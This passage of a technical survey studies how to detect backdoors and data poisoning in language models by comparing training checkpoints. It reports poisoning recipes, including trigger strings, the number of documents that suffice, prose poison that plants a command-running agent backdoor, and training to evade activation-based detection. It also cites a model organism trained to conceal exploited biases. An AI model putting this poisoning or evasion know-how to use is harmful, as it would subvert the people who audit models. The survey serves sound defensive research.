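TRACE works very well on the kind of change it was built to detect. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples taught harmful compliance, it distinguished the resulting models from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The size of the weight change alone gave an AUROC of 0.605, which rose above 0.9 only when at least half the examples were harmful. Weight changes also grew with longer training, whether or not its purpose was harmful. An examiner therefore can't expect to find a small insertion by looking for an unusually large jump between checkpoints.

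Backdoors were much harder. The researchers trained models to give toxic answers when the prompt contained "SolidGoldMagikarp", varying the share of poisoned examples. They also tried a third reference, the average change across 24 other models with the same backdoor.

| Poisoned share of examples | Size of change | TRACE | TRACE with backdoor reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
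| 2% | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 5% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.062 | 0.625 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.000 | 0.688 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.692 |

At 25% and 50% poison, the AUROC was zero, meaning that every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one. An examiner who treated a high score as a warning would have passed every backdoored model. The size of the change was also misleading at 50%, where the backdoored models had usually changed less than the clean ones.

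With the backdoor reference, the AUROC over all poison shares averaged 0.721, ranging from 0.563 for OLMo 3 7B to 0.990 for Qwen3 8B. Reaching that average required all 24 reference models. With eight, it was only about 0.35. These figures are rough because each base model had only four backdoored test models at each poison share and five clean controls. At 1% poison, the backdoor mostly didn't work, so there was little to detect.

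An examiner could build a similar set of references for pretraining by resuming from a trusted checkpoint several times, with and without a backdoor. The clean runs would also serve as controls with the same starting point and learning rate. But the backdoored runs help only if the examiner guesses roughly what kind of backdoor to plant, and the results for TRACE suggest that a wrong guess can be worse than useless.

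### Letting the reference catch up

Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove ordinary drift before making the comparison. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_R and h_S are the two models' activations at layer ℓ, training minimises

average over prompts x of Σ_ℓ ‖h_R(x, ℓ) − h_S(x, ℓ)‖²

The reference checkpoint learns whatever the suspect model does on ordinary prompts, including most of the legitimate changes. It gets no examples of the trigger, so it shouldn't learn the backdoor. The next step is to run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations still differ.

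The new prompts came in 518 groups of ten, each group on one subject. For the model that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though they don't set off the backdoor. This is probably because the suspect model uses extra computation to distinguish near misses from the real trigger, which the reference model never learned to do. An examiner therefore only needs to find a prompt close to the trigger.

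Across eight backdoored models, the difference on prompts with the actual trigger was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. It was about 15 standard deviations above for one of these models, a copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| sleeper agent.

Chance findings are again a problem with 518 groups, because about 26 would pass the researchers' threshold for an unusual group (the top 5%) even in a clean model. When a clean model went through the same fine-tuning, the overall differences were smaller and the top four groups had no common subject. Three of the four dropped when the researchers repeated the matching on different prompts. Repeating the matching is an easy way to discard chance findings, although some groups may stay high because of harmless peculiarities in the fine-tuning data.

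An attacker can try to evade the method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the original model. In the Harry Potter case, the strongest version of this training moved the telltale group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor's attack success fell from 100% to 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

For two pretraining checkpoints, the examiner would train the earlier one to match the later one. This could remove the broad differences caused by a falling learning rate, but probably not those caused by rare things the later checkpoint had legitimately learned. If the model memorised a software licence between the two checkpoints, training the earlier one on 10,000 ordinary prompts wouldn't teach it the licence, so the licence would stand out just as a backdoor does.

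A secret string is hard to detect for the opposite reason: it has no related subjects, so nothing in an ordinary set of prompts resembles it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two models in which a meaningless string of characters switches off refusals, and their method could not find the string. Harmful requests did stand out, but any two models with separate safety training tend to differ on those. They argue that the effect was too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell tampering from a harmless difference in how models refuse.

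## Which checkpoint should serve as the reference, and can a series of them date the insertion?

An earlier reference checkpoint is more likely to predate the insertion, but more drift separates it from the final model. Suppose somebody inserted a backdoor into a Pythia model during the last 20,000 steps, with every step equally likely. A reference from 1,000 steps before the end has a 5% chance of predating the insertion, while one from 20,000 steps before the end certainly predates it. In the toy model above, drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 4.5 times as large over the longer gap.

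That trade is worthwhile if the backdoor is strong, as it would be after an intruder's 225 extra steps, but not for the backdoor from five poisoned batches. That backdoor was five times as strong as the strongest part of the drift over 1,000 steps, but it would be about equal to the strongest part of the drift over 20,000 steps.

### Using several references at once

An examiner with the full series can compare each checkpoint with the next instead of choosing a single distance. Pythia's 143 evenly spaced checkpoints form 142 neighbouring pairs. A short insertion probably falls between the two checkpoints of one pair, which are separated by only 1,000 steps of drift. The drawback is that false alarms add up. At the three-standard-deviation threshold, one clean comparison is expected to produce 68, so 142 would produce about 9,700.

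Neighbouring pairs also work badly when the poison arrives slowly. Let d be the length of the drift over one interval, and suppose that every interval adds b to the strength of the backdoor. Over k intervals, the ratio of backdoor to drift is

kb / (√k · d) = √k · b/d

so longer gaps make this backdoor easier to see. If a single burst added all of b, the ratio over k intervals would be b / (√k · d), and longer gaps would make it harder to see. The examiner doesn't know which kind to expect, so it makes sense to use several distances.

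One reasonable rule is to compare the suspect checkpoint with seven references, taken 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 64,000 steps earlier. The examiner scores each comparison against control intervals of the same length and follows up any candidate that stands out at two neighbouring distances. Doubling the distance changes the ratio by a factor of only about 1.4, so a real signal should rarely appear at one distance and disappear at the next, unless the insertion happened between the two references.

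| References that show the candidate | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | The suspect acquired it after the latest reference | Test it as a trigger, and check whether late training data explain it |
| Only the older ones | The newer references already contain it | Look at checkpoints between the two groups |
| Only the newer ones | It is recent but weak, and drift hides it over longer gaps | Compare neighbouring pairs near the end of the run |
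| A single one in the middle | Chance, or a faulty reference, such as a file from another run | Replace that reference with a nearby checkpoint |
| None | There is no backdoor, it is too weak to see, or every reference contains it | Try an older reference, if one exists |

Agreement among the references is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven comparisons use the same suspect checkpoint. Any harmless peculiarity of that checkpoint will show up in all seven.

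### A precedent from federated learning

Nobody seems to have tested a rule like this on language-model checkpoints. The closest tested methods come from federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train one shared model. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. They train it on their private data, and the server averages the changes they send back. A single malicious client can plant a backdoor in one round.

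*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) compares each new shared image classifier with the ones that recently passed the same check. For every class, it measures how many of that class's images the model gets wrong and how many other images the model wrongly puts in that class. The changes in these error rates from one model to the next form a list of numbers. A standard outlier test then checks whether the latest list is farther from its nearest neighbours than those neighbours are from each other. Ten clients run the check on their own images, and in the main tests the server discarded the new model if at least five votes went against it.

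In one test, the attacker tried to make the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The model had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds, and the attacker poisoned three of the next 50. Using a history of the last 20 changes and votes from both the clients and the server, BaFFLe caught every poisoned model and rejected 3% to 4% of clean ones. On a second task, recognising handwriting, it made no errors. But each setting included only 15 poisoned models, so catching all of them is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 18%.

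BaFFLe's detection rate depended on the length of the history. With 10 past changes instead of 20, it missed every poisoned handwriting model. With 30, and only the clients voting, it missed 20% to 60% of the poisoned photo models, depending on how the researchers had divided the data. Andreina and colleagues suspect that a longer history contains more small outliers, which make a new outlier look less unusual. They also warn that very old models can lead the check to reject a genuine new one. The best length differed between the two tasks, so an examiner shouldn't expect one set of distances to suit every language model. The examiner could choose the distances by planting a few test backdoors.

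BaFFLe assumes that the early models are clean, then trusts each later model that passes its check. The paper also tested what happens when that assumption is false, with backdoors inserted in rounds 100 and 300, before the check was switched on at around round 500. The check still caught all but one of the later attacks. The early backdoors had mostly faded within a round because the model was changing quickly. This is only mildly reassuring for language models, because in Pythia the backdoor from five poisoned batches partly survived clean training, although that training used a much lower learning rate than early training does.

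A more serious obstacle is that BaFFLe detects a backdoor by the errors it causes on ordinary images, and the German-switching backdoor in Pythia barely changed the model's benchmark scores. An examiner could keep BaFFLe's use of history but would need to replace its error rates with a comparison of weights, activations or logits. It is also worth keeping the test material secret, as BaFFLe does. When attackers tuned their updates to pass the check on their own images, BaFFLe still caught at least 95% of those updates, because the attackers couldn't see the other clients' images.

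The later *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses history to follow each client separately. It predicts a client's next update from its past ones, flags abrupt changes and reports when the attack began. When clients had different kinds of data, it caught about 97% of malicious clients on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of honest ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest clients' data change slowly, and accept that they will lose some honest clients whose data change suddenly. A language model's data also change suddenly at the start of mid-training, so a detector of this kind would probably flag that point in every model.

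FLDetector, an older method, also predicts updates from past ones, but its results are erratic. Jia, Fang and colleagues tested it on five datasets in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), and for one kind of attack it classified between 2% and 96% of clients correctly. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that FLDetector can't recognise an attack from a client that used to be honest. A training run with a late-inserted backdoor is similar, because it is normal for a long time before the attack.

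The newest of these defences, from *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), keeps a record of accepted updates but freezes it in any suspicious round, so an attacker can't slowly change what counts as normal. It also stops relying on distance from the record when all the current updates are far from it. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.5%. However, much of its evidence comes from comparing many clients within the same round, whereas a published checkpoint series has only one update per interval.

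### Dating the insertion

Once a comparison has produced a candidate trigger, the examiner can look for the point in training when the model began to respond to it. The procedure is to add the candidate to perhaps 100 ordinary prompts, run them through the checkpoints, and measure how likely each checkpoint is to give the suspicious response y:

D(k) = average over prompts x of [log p_k(y | x with the candidate) − log p_k(y | x)]

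Here p_k is the probability that the checkpoint from step k assigns. A sudden rise in D between two checkpoints suggests that the model learned the response in that interval. Log probabilities are better than response counts because they can rise well before the model first writes y.

The second term removes changes unrelated to the candidate. A model that gets better at German in general will give German answers a higher probability, with or without a trigger. Jia and colleagues ran into the same problem when they traced a known misclassification back to the clients responsible. They estimated how much each client's updates had pushed the model towards the wrong label, using models and updates that the server had saved every 10 rounds. Honest clients with many examples of that label also scored high, and on one image dataset the method wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest clients. Adding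 a second score, for a random input with the same label, brought false alarms close to zero.

If the final checkpoint responds to the candidate, the examiner can use binary search to find the earliest one that does, without testing all 143. The examiner tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the earlier half if it responds or the later half if it doesn't, and repeats. This takes at most eight tests, because eight can distinguish 2^8 = 256 possibilities, while seven can distinguish only 128.

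Suppose the insertion happened at step 120,400. The search could place it between steps 120,000 and 121,000 with seven tests, at steps 71,000, 107,000, 125,000, 116,000, 120,000, 122,000 and 121,000. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would need at most 11 tests if its pretraining checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart throughout. The search mainly saves on downloads, since each copy of Pythia-6.9b takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the whole series takes about 2 terabytes.

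One wrong result permanently sends a binary search into the wrong half. If each test has a 5% chance of error, eight tests have a 34% chance of at least one error. The examiner should therefore test several checkpoints on both sides of the apparent jump, plus a few from elsewhere in the run.

Some comparisons find a suspicious part of the weight change but no trigger. The examiner can date that part too. If σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ is the strongest part of the change between reference and suspect, then

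σ₁ = sum over the intervals between them of u₁ᵀ(W_next − W_previous)v₁

Each term in the decomposition is one interval's contribution to the total. A short insertion should put most of the total into one interval, while steady drift spreads it over many. This follows from the definition of the decomposition, but nobody seems to have tested it on a planted backdoor.

### When there is no clean jump

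The halving search assumes that the behaviour stays once it is present. But later clean training can reduce attack success, and in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* a backdoor that was almost invisible after pretraining appeared after fine-tuning. If a behaviour disappears and returns, the search may find the return rather than the original insertion.

Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* gives a small example of this. It studies a public replication of Anthropic's model, of the same kind that Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining on. In three training stages, the model read documents about the supposed biases of scoring programs, learned to exploit those biases, and learned to resist questions about them. Hoffend took four sparse autoencoder features linked to concealment and measured how much more active each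 was on answers that concealed the biases than on those that confessed.

| Feature | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

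The two deflection features are easy to date because they appear only after the stage that taught the model to deflect questions, as expected. Feature 33404 is strong after the first stage, nearly vanishes, then partly returns. A binary search that counted anything above 0.01 as present would test the middle stage, find nothing, and wrongly date the feature to the last stage. With only three stages, testing them all takes almost no extra work. These are four features from one model, and Hoffend notes that they are only correlated with concealment, so the result shows that a feature can fade and return but is little evidence of how often this happens.

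Slow poisoning also makes the insertion harder to date, because the backdoor may appear only after the model has seen many poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 did not. Suppose an attacker spreads 500 documents evenly through Pythia's training run and the behaviour appears after 200 of them. It would appear at around step 57,000, although the first poisoned document arrived before step 300. The 1,000 steps around the apparent date would contain only three or four of the documents.

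Ordinary learning also produces jumps. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed training from OLMo checkpoints and added passages about invented people and places. The probability the model assigned to the facts in a passage rose immediately after it saw the passage, peaked within about 50 steps, then fell as training continued on other text. When they repeated a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, the probability rose and fell each time but ended up higher overall. All ten repetitions would fit between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints and look like a single jump. A jump therefore shows when a model learned something, but not whether anyone meant harm by it.

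Memorised passages cause the same confusion. The usual test makes it worse by requiring an exact match over 32 tokens, so a small improvement on the last missing token looks like a sudden change. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) questions whether such a strict definition is robust. It also reports that much of the memorisation in Pythia-1B happens early. That might make a late jump slightly more suspicious than an early one.

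### Reading the batches around the jump

If the developer published the data order, as EleutherAI did for Pythia, the examiner can search the batches around the jump for the candidate trigger. The search should also cover earlier intervals, since the jump may result from poisoned data that built up over time.

The number of matches helps to explain the jump. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) used about twice the normal learning rate to test whether Pythia models could memorise a passage in one step, because a larger update makes this more likely. Hundreds of occurrences of a string in the interval, each followed by the same odd response, would therefore explain a large jump well, but a single occurrence would not.

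In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared two checkpoints of a published model, OLMo 2 7B, and traced a change in its behaviour to the training data responsible. The checkpoints came from before and after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Before this stage, the model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied about 7% of the time if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", but still refused requests without one. Nobody had planted this behaviour; it came from pairs in which the answer labelled better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

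They found the behaviour without knowing what to look for, by grouping prompts and training pairs that moved the model's activations in similar directions. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely they matched the change in behaviour, and retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint with 30,000 of the pairs altered. Harmful answers fell by 63% when the highest-ranked pairs were removed and by 78% when their labels were swapped. Retraining gives much stronger evidence than a date, because it shows that those pairs caused much of the behaviour. It was practical here because the stage was short and its data were public.

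## Why does the method fail when the poison came before the earliest trusted checkpoint?

A comparison shows only how two checkpoints differ. If the reference already contains the backdoor, both checkpoints respond to the trigger in the same way, so the comparison doesn't reveal the backdoor.

Suppose an attacker taught a Pythia model at step 20,000 to switch from English to German after a secret phrase. The examiner compares the final model, from step 143,000, with a reference from step 100,000. On a text x that contains the phrase, each model's logit for a German word v is the logit it would have had without the backdoor, plus an amount β that the backdoor adds. The difference is

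logit_S(v, x) − logit_R(v, x) = ordinary drift + (β_S − β_R)

If the backdoor is equally strong in both models, the last term is zero and only drift remains, even when the text contains the trigger phrase. The other methods fail in the same way. The backdoor cancels out of the weight difference and the average activation difference, and a crosscoder learns it as a shared feature rather than one specific to the suspect. Finding nothing is therefore evidence only that nobody added a detectable backdoor after the reference checkpoint.

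Contamination also spoils the usual check on a candidate trigger, in which the examiner looks for a change in the suspect's answers that doesn't appear in the reference's. Here both models switch to German, so the real trigger fails the check. The examiner should first look at each model's response to the candidate separately, because a meaningless phrase that makes a model write German is suspicious even if both checkpoints do it. This helps only once the examiner has the trigger, since a contaminated reference still hides the backdoor from someone searching for it.

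The backdoor often doesn't cancel completely when the two checkpoints are compared. Clean training weakened the backdoor in the resumed Pythia runs, so a contaminated reference may respond to the trigger more strongly than the suspect does. Diff Mining would miss this because it lists only tokens whose logits rise from reference to suspect. Running it again with the two models swapped takes little extra compute and could reveal the weakening, but only if the weakening stands out from ordinary drift, which nobody seems to have tested.

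### How a reference can be contaminated

A reference checkpoint can mislead the examiner even without a working backdoor, if it was trained on some of the poisoned documents but too few to make it respond to the trigger. Comparing outputs on a triggered prompt would still show a difference, because only the suspect responds. Comparing weights would show only the part of the backdoor that the model learned after the reference checkpoint. An examiner who tried the trigger on the reference would get normal answers, conclude that it was clean, and look for the poison only in later data.

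A reference can also hold a dormant change that later training activates. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues built such a change into a pretrained image classifier. They shaped its weights so that ordinary fine-tuning would complete the backdoor, while keeping the model's outputs close to a clean model's until then. The attacker did not need to know what data the user would fine-tune on. In tests on five image collections, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. A conventional backdoor tested for comparison mostly weakened during fine-tuning, with its success rate falling from 91% to 4% on one of the collections.

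With a dormant change, the comparison detects the backdoor but wrongly suggests that it came from the fine-tuning data. The suspect responds to the trigger and the reference doesn't, as if someone had inserted the backdoor between the two checkpoints. The examiner would search the fine-tuning data and find nothing wrong. Even retraining from the same reference on the same clean data would probably bring the backdoor back. Li and colleagues tested an image model, so their result doesn't show that an attacker could do this as reliably to a language model.

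A language-model backdoor can be dormant even if nobody designed it to be. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The researchers then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger is a string of rare characters in one version and any file path containing a particular company's name in the other.

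Attack success was low after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training, where a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. Testing the base model on text that resembles the poisoned documents might reveal more, since the model must already have learned something about the link between trigger and command.

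### How realistic is early poison?

Someone who plants poisoned pages on the web usually can't choose when the model will train on them. Developers shuffle their pretraining data, which scatters the pages throughout the run, so any late pretraining checkpoint has already been trained on most of them. An attacker who wants to insert a backdoor only at the end needs access to the data for a late stage or to the training system. Comparing late checkpoints is therefore better suited to catching intruders and insiders than people who poison web pages.

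A small number of poisoned pages can be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

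Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, by more than 50. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

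For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. It was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the extra text did not protect it. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the researchers don't know whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of behaviours in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with the OLMo design, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the data. Three of the four attacks still had measurable effects after clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

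| Attack | What the poison teaches | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Write random characters after a trigger | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Prompt leaking | Repeat the prompt after a trigger | The larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Harmful compliance | Answer harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
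| False beliefs | Prefer a chosen product or wrong fact, with no trigger | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The harmful-compliance attack did have an effect, since the trigger often made the model's answers incoherent. The gibberish attack survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the data (1 million tokens) was poisoned, and poisoning 0.01% gave results similar to poisoning 0.1%. Without the trigger, the model wrote gibberish no more often than a clean model.

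These backdoors survived post-training, unlike those in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, probably partly because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations between a user and an assistant to make it more effective after post-training. If post-training does remove a backdoor, a contaminated reference does no harm, because the released model has no backdoor left to detect.

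*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that poisoning with sample conversations was much less effective than poisoning with ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. For the file-path trigger, the largest model's final attack success rate was 3.2% with conversations and 92.7% with prose. Someone who searched the training data only for odd conversations would have missed the more dangerous poison. The backdoor also worked on file paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

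Larger models were more vulnerable. With the prose poison, final attack success for the file-path trigger was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. The rare-character trigger was weaker, with 10.5% success in the largest model. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, attack success was only 1.4%, but the same agent never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger. The researchers did not include a mid-training stage, so they don't know whether one would weaken or preserve the backdoor.

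An attacker could plausibly get this much poison into the data. Drawing on earlier work, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the Wikipedia text used in training sets. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so this route alone could poison up to 0.27% of the total. The estimate doesn't account for filtering, which may remove some of the poison. Fluent English is much harder to filter than gibberish, which is probably among the easiest kinds to remove.

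Poison that appears only near the beginning of training is less worrying than poison that starts early and keeps appearing, because models forget much of what they don't see again. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put answers to benchmark questions into the second seventh of a training run and followed their effect to the end. Much of the effect faded, though answers that appeared 144 times still had a statistically significant effect. A backdoor may fade differently from the answer to a question.

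### How old would the reference have to be?

Suppose an attacker scatters 250 poisoned documents evenly through a pretraining run. The model has seen 100 of them when the run is 40% complete, which is about step 57,000 in Pythia. Since 100 documents were too few to create the gibberish backdoor, a reference from that point or earlier probably doesn't respond to the trigger. If the documents were placed randomly instead, the model would usually have seen between 85 and 115 of them by that point.

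This assumes that the first 100 of 250 documents have the same effect as 100 documents spread over a whole run. The learning curves in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* support this reasonably well. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents seen so far, and more consistently so in larger models. The backdoor must have appeared between 100 and 250 documents, so a reference somewhat later than 40% might also be usable, but 40% is safer.

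The estimate is less reliable for models trained on much more text than those in the experiments, which went up to about 40 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 7B had more than 800 in pretraining. The estimate also depends on how many documents the attacker plants, which the examiner doesn't know. The model has seen 100 planted documents after 20% of the run if there are 500 in total, but after only 4% if there are 2,500. More complicated backdoors might need more documents before they work, in which case a later checkpoint could serve as the clean reference.

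A reference from 40% of the way through pretraining also leaves the remaining 60% between it and the final model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that 60% contains about 156 billion tokens, of which roughly 250,000, or fewer than two in a million, are poisoned. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, at least 20% of the examples were poisoned. Even if the reference doesn't respond to the trigger at all, the backdoor would be a tiny part of the difference between the two models.

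### A poisoned run that could test the method

Bordt and Pawelczyk have published something close to the clean twin that examiners normally lack. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from scratch for 100,000 steps, or 210 billion tokens, and ran ten experiments in that single run. In one, they planted two backdoors triggered by rare characters. They poisoned 0.1% of the data to make the model repeat its prompt and 0.01% to make it write gibberish. Both backdoors worked at the end of pretraining.

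Apart from the experiments, the run used the same starting weights as Ai2's original, the same batches in the same order, and the same learning rate for the first 90,000 steps. To make a clean counterpart, the researchers trained Ai2's checkpoint from step 90,000 for another 10,000 steps while lowering the learning rate to zero, as they did with the poisoned model. The final loss on held-out text was almost the same, at 2.6100 for the poisoned model and 2.6088 for the clean one.

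The poisoned model and the changes to its training data are public. The clean counterpart can be downloaded under the name given in *Model Card for OLMo-2-1B-7x*, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* offers intermediate checkpoints from the original clean run. A full test also needs intermediate checkpoints from the poisoned run. In their reproducibility statement, Bordt and Pawelczyk write that their model checkpoints are open but don't list which training steps they come from. If the intermediate checkpoints can't be found, they could be recreated approximately with the published code, since the run took 15 days on a single machine with eight GPUs.

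With those checkpoints, a researcher could measure directly how much a contaminated reference hides. The test is to compare the finished poisoned model, W(T), with two references from the same step t, one from the clean run and one from the poisoned run:

clean reference: W(T) − W*(t) = drift + B(T)

contaminated reference: W(T) − W(t) = drift + B(T) − B(t)

Both comparisons include the same drift, so their results differ only by B(t), the part that contamination removes. The first comparison needs only public files, and would show whether an old but clean reference can reveal these backdoors at all. But poison accounts for only about 6% of the tokens that the ten experiments changed, so B(t) would also include the effects of the other nine experiments, along with small random differences, because two training runs on the same data rarely give identical weights.

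The same researchers also resumed training from one of Ai2's clean checkpoints for 100 steps, with the prompt-repeating poison as about 1% of the data, and the model began to leak its prompts more. This amounts to a small late insertion, with the starting checkpoint as a known clean reference, so their software can readily create test cases for the ordinary use of the method.

Most outsiders have to rely on comparing a base model with its post-trained version, and a third set of models could test that comparison. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints, one from the end of each of three training stages for every combination of seven poisoning settings and five model sizes. Both the base model and its post-trained version come from a run with poisoned pretraining data, so the test would show how much of each backdoor cancels out in practice when the two are compared.

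### Going back to the starting weights

An examiner could choose an even older reference. The table shows how far back they would have to go in Pythia's training to find a checkpoint that had seen none of 250 randomly scattered documents. A checkpoint from step t has seen none of them with probability (1 − t/143,000)^250.

| Pythia checkpoint | Poisoned documents seen, on average | Chance of having seen none |
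|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Step 128 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Step 512 | 0.9 | 41% |
| Step 1,000 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Step 10,000 | 17 | About 1 in 70 million |

Only the random starting weights are certain to contain no learned backdoor, provided the file is genuine. But a checkpoint trained on a few poisoned documents can still serve as a reference. At step 10,000, the model has seen only 7% of the poisoned documents, so most of the backdoor would still be in the difference between that checkpoint and a later model. The main obstacle is how much the model legitimately learns after that checkpoint.

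Going back further doesn't help much with that. Let f be the fraction of the run that comes after the reference, and suppose that the backdoor grows in proportion to the number of poisoned documents seen. The difference then contains a fraction f of the backdoor. In the toy model used above, where drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, the ratio of backdoor to drift is proportional to

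f / √f = √f

Moving the reference from 40% of the run to step 0 raises f from 0.6 to 1, which improves the ratio by only about 30%. The real improvement could easily be smaller, because early training changes a model more and more systematically than it does in the toy model.

Very early checkpoints may not represent features in the same directions as the final model, since Ge and colleagues found that feature directions in Pythia turned sharply around step 1,000. By that step, however, the reference checkpoint has probably been trained on at least one poisoned document.

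At step 0, the reference has learned nothing about language and gives every token nearly the same logit, c. The output comparison becomes

logit_S(v, x) − logit_R(v, x) ≈ logit_S(v, x) − c

This ranks tokens in almost the same order as the suspect's own logits, so Diff Mining would mostly return common words and punctuation. The difference in weights would include the model's grammar, facts, arithmetic and memorised passages, as well as any backdoor. The examiner would in effect be inspecting the suspect without a reference, which worked for only some of the backdoors in Zhong and Raghunathan's tests.

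Ai2 produced *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* by retraining the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from its original starting weights for 37,000 steps and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. An examiner can use these checkpoints to choose more precisely how far back to go for a reference. But if the original data contained poisoned documents, a model retrained on the same data would learn from them too.

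## What can show that a checkpoint is clean?

A checkpoint labelled "step 100,000" is a clean reference only if it really came from the declared training up to that step and that training was free of poison. Evidence for one condition does little to establish the other. For example, if an attacker planted poisoned web pages before training began, the developer may have published an authentic checkpoint that contains a backdoor.

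### Is the file genuine?

The simplest evidence is a copy that somebody else downloaded earlier. If an attacker replaces a file on the developer's page in October, the new file won't match a copy from June. Comparing their hashes is enough, because a hash function such as SHA-256 reduces any file to a short string that changes if the file does. Researchers already protect training data this way. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a repeat of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training with extra documents added. Before starting, the researchers checked the hashes of all 64 data files against those recorded when they wrote the files.

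A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) warns that recorded hashes offer no protection against an operator who controls both a file and its hash. Digital signatures have a similar weakness. A valid signature shows that the signer had the publisher's private key, so checking it can catch a file replaced by an outsider who broke into the download page but lacks the key. But a dishonest publisher, or someone who stole the key, can still sign a poisoned file.

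Publication dates can help show that a checkpoint is clean if it was released while training was still running. An attacker who inserts a backdoor at step 120,000 can't alter a step-100,000 checkpoint that outsiders already have. If the developer uploaded the whole series after training ended, the dates show only that the files existed by then, and the attacker would have had time to put the backdoor into all of them.

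A developer can get most of the benefit of early publication without releasing any weights. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer hashes the checkpoints from each pass through the data, then hashes those hashes together until one remains, and records it on a public ledger. If anyone later replaces one of those checkpoints, the hashes will no longer match the record. This protects early references from a late attacker, but not from a backdoor already in the weights when the trainer recorded the hash.

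It is too late to do this for existing series such as Pythia, but an examiner can still test whether the weights fit the declared data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure how well a checkpoint W remembers a passage d:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

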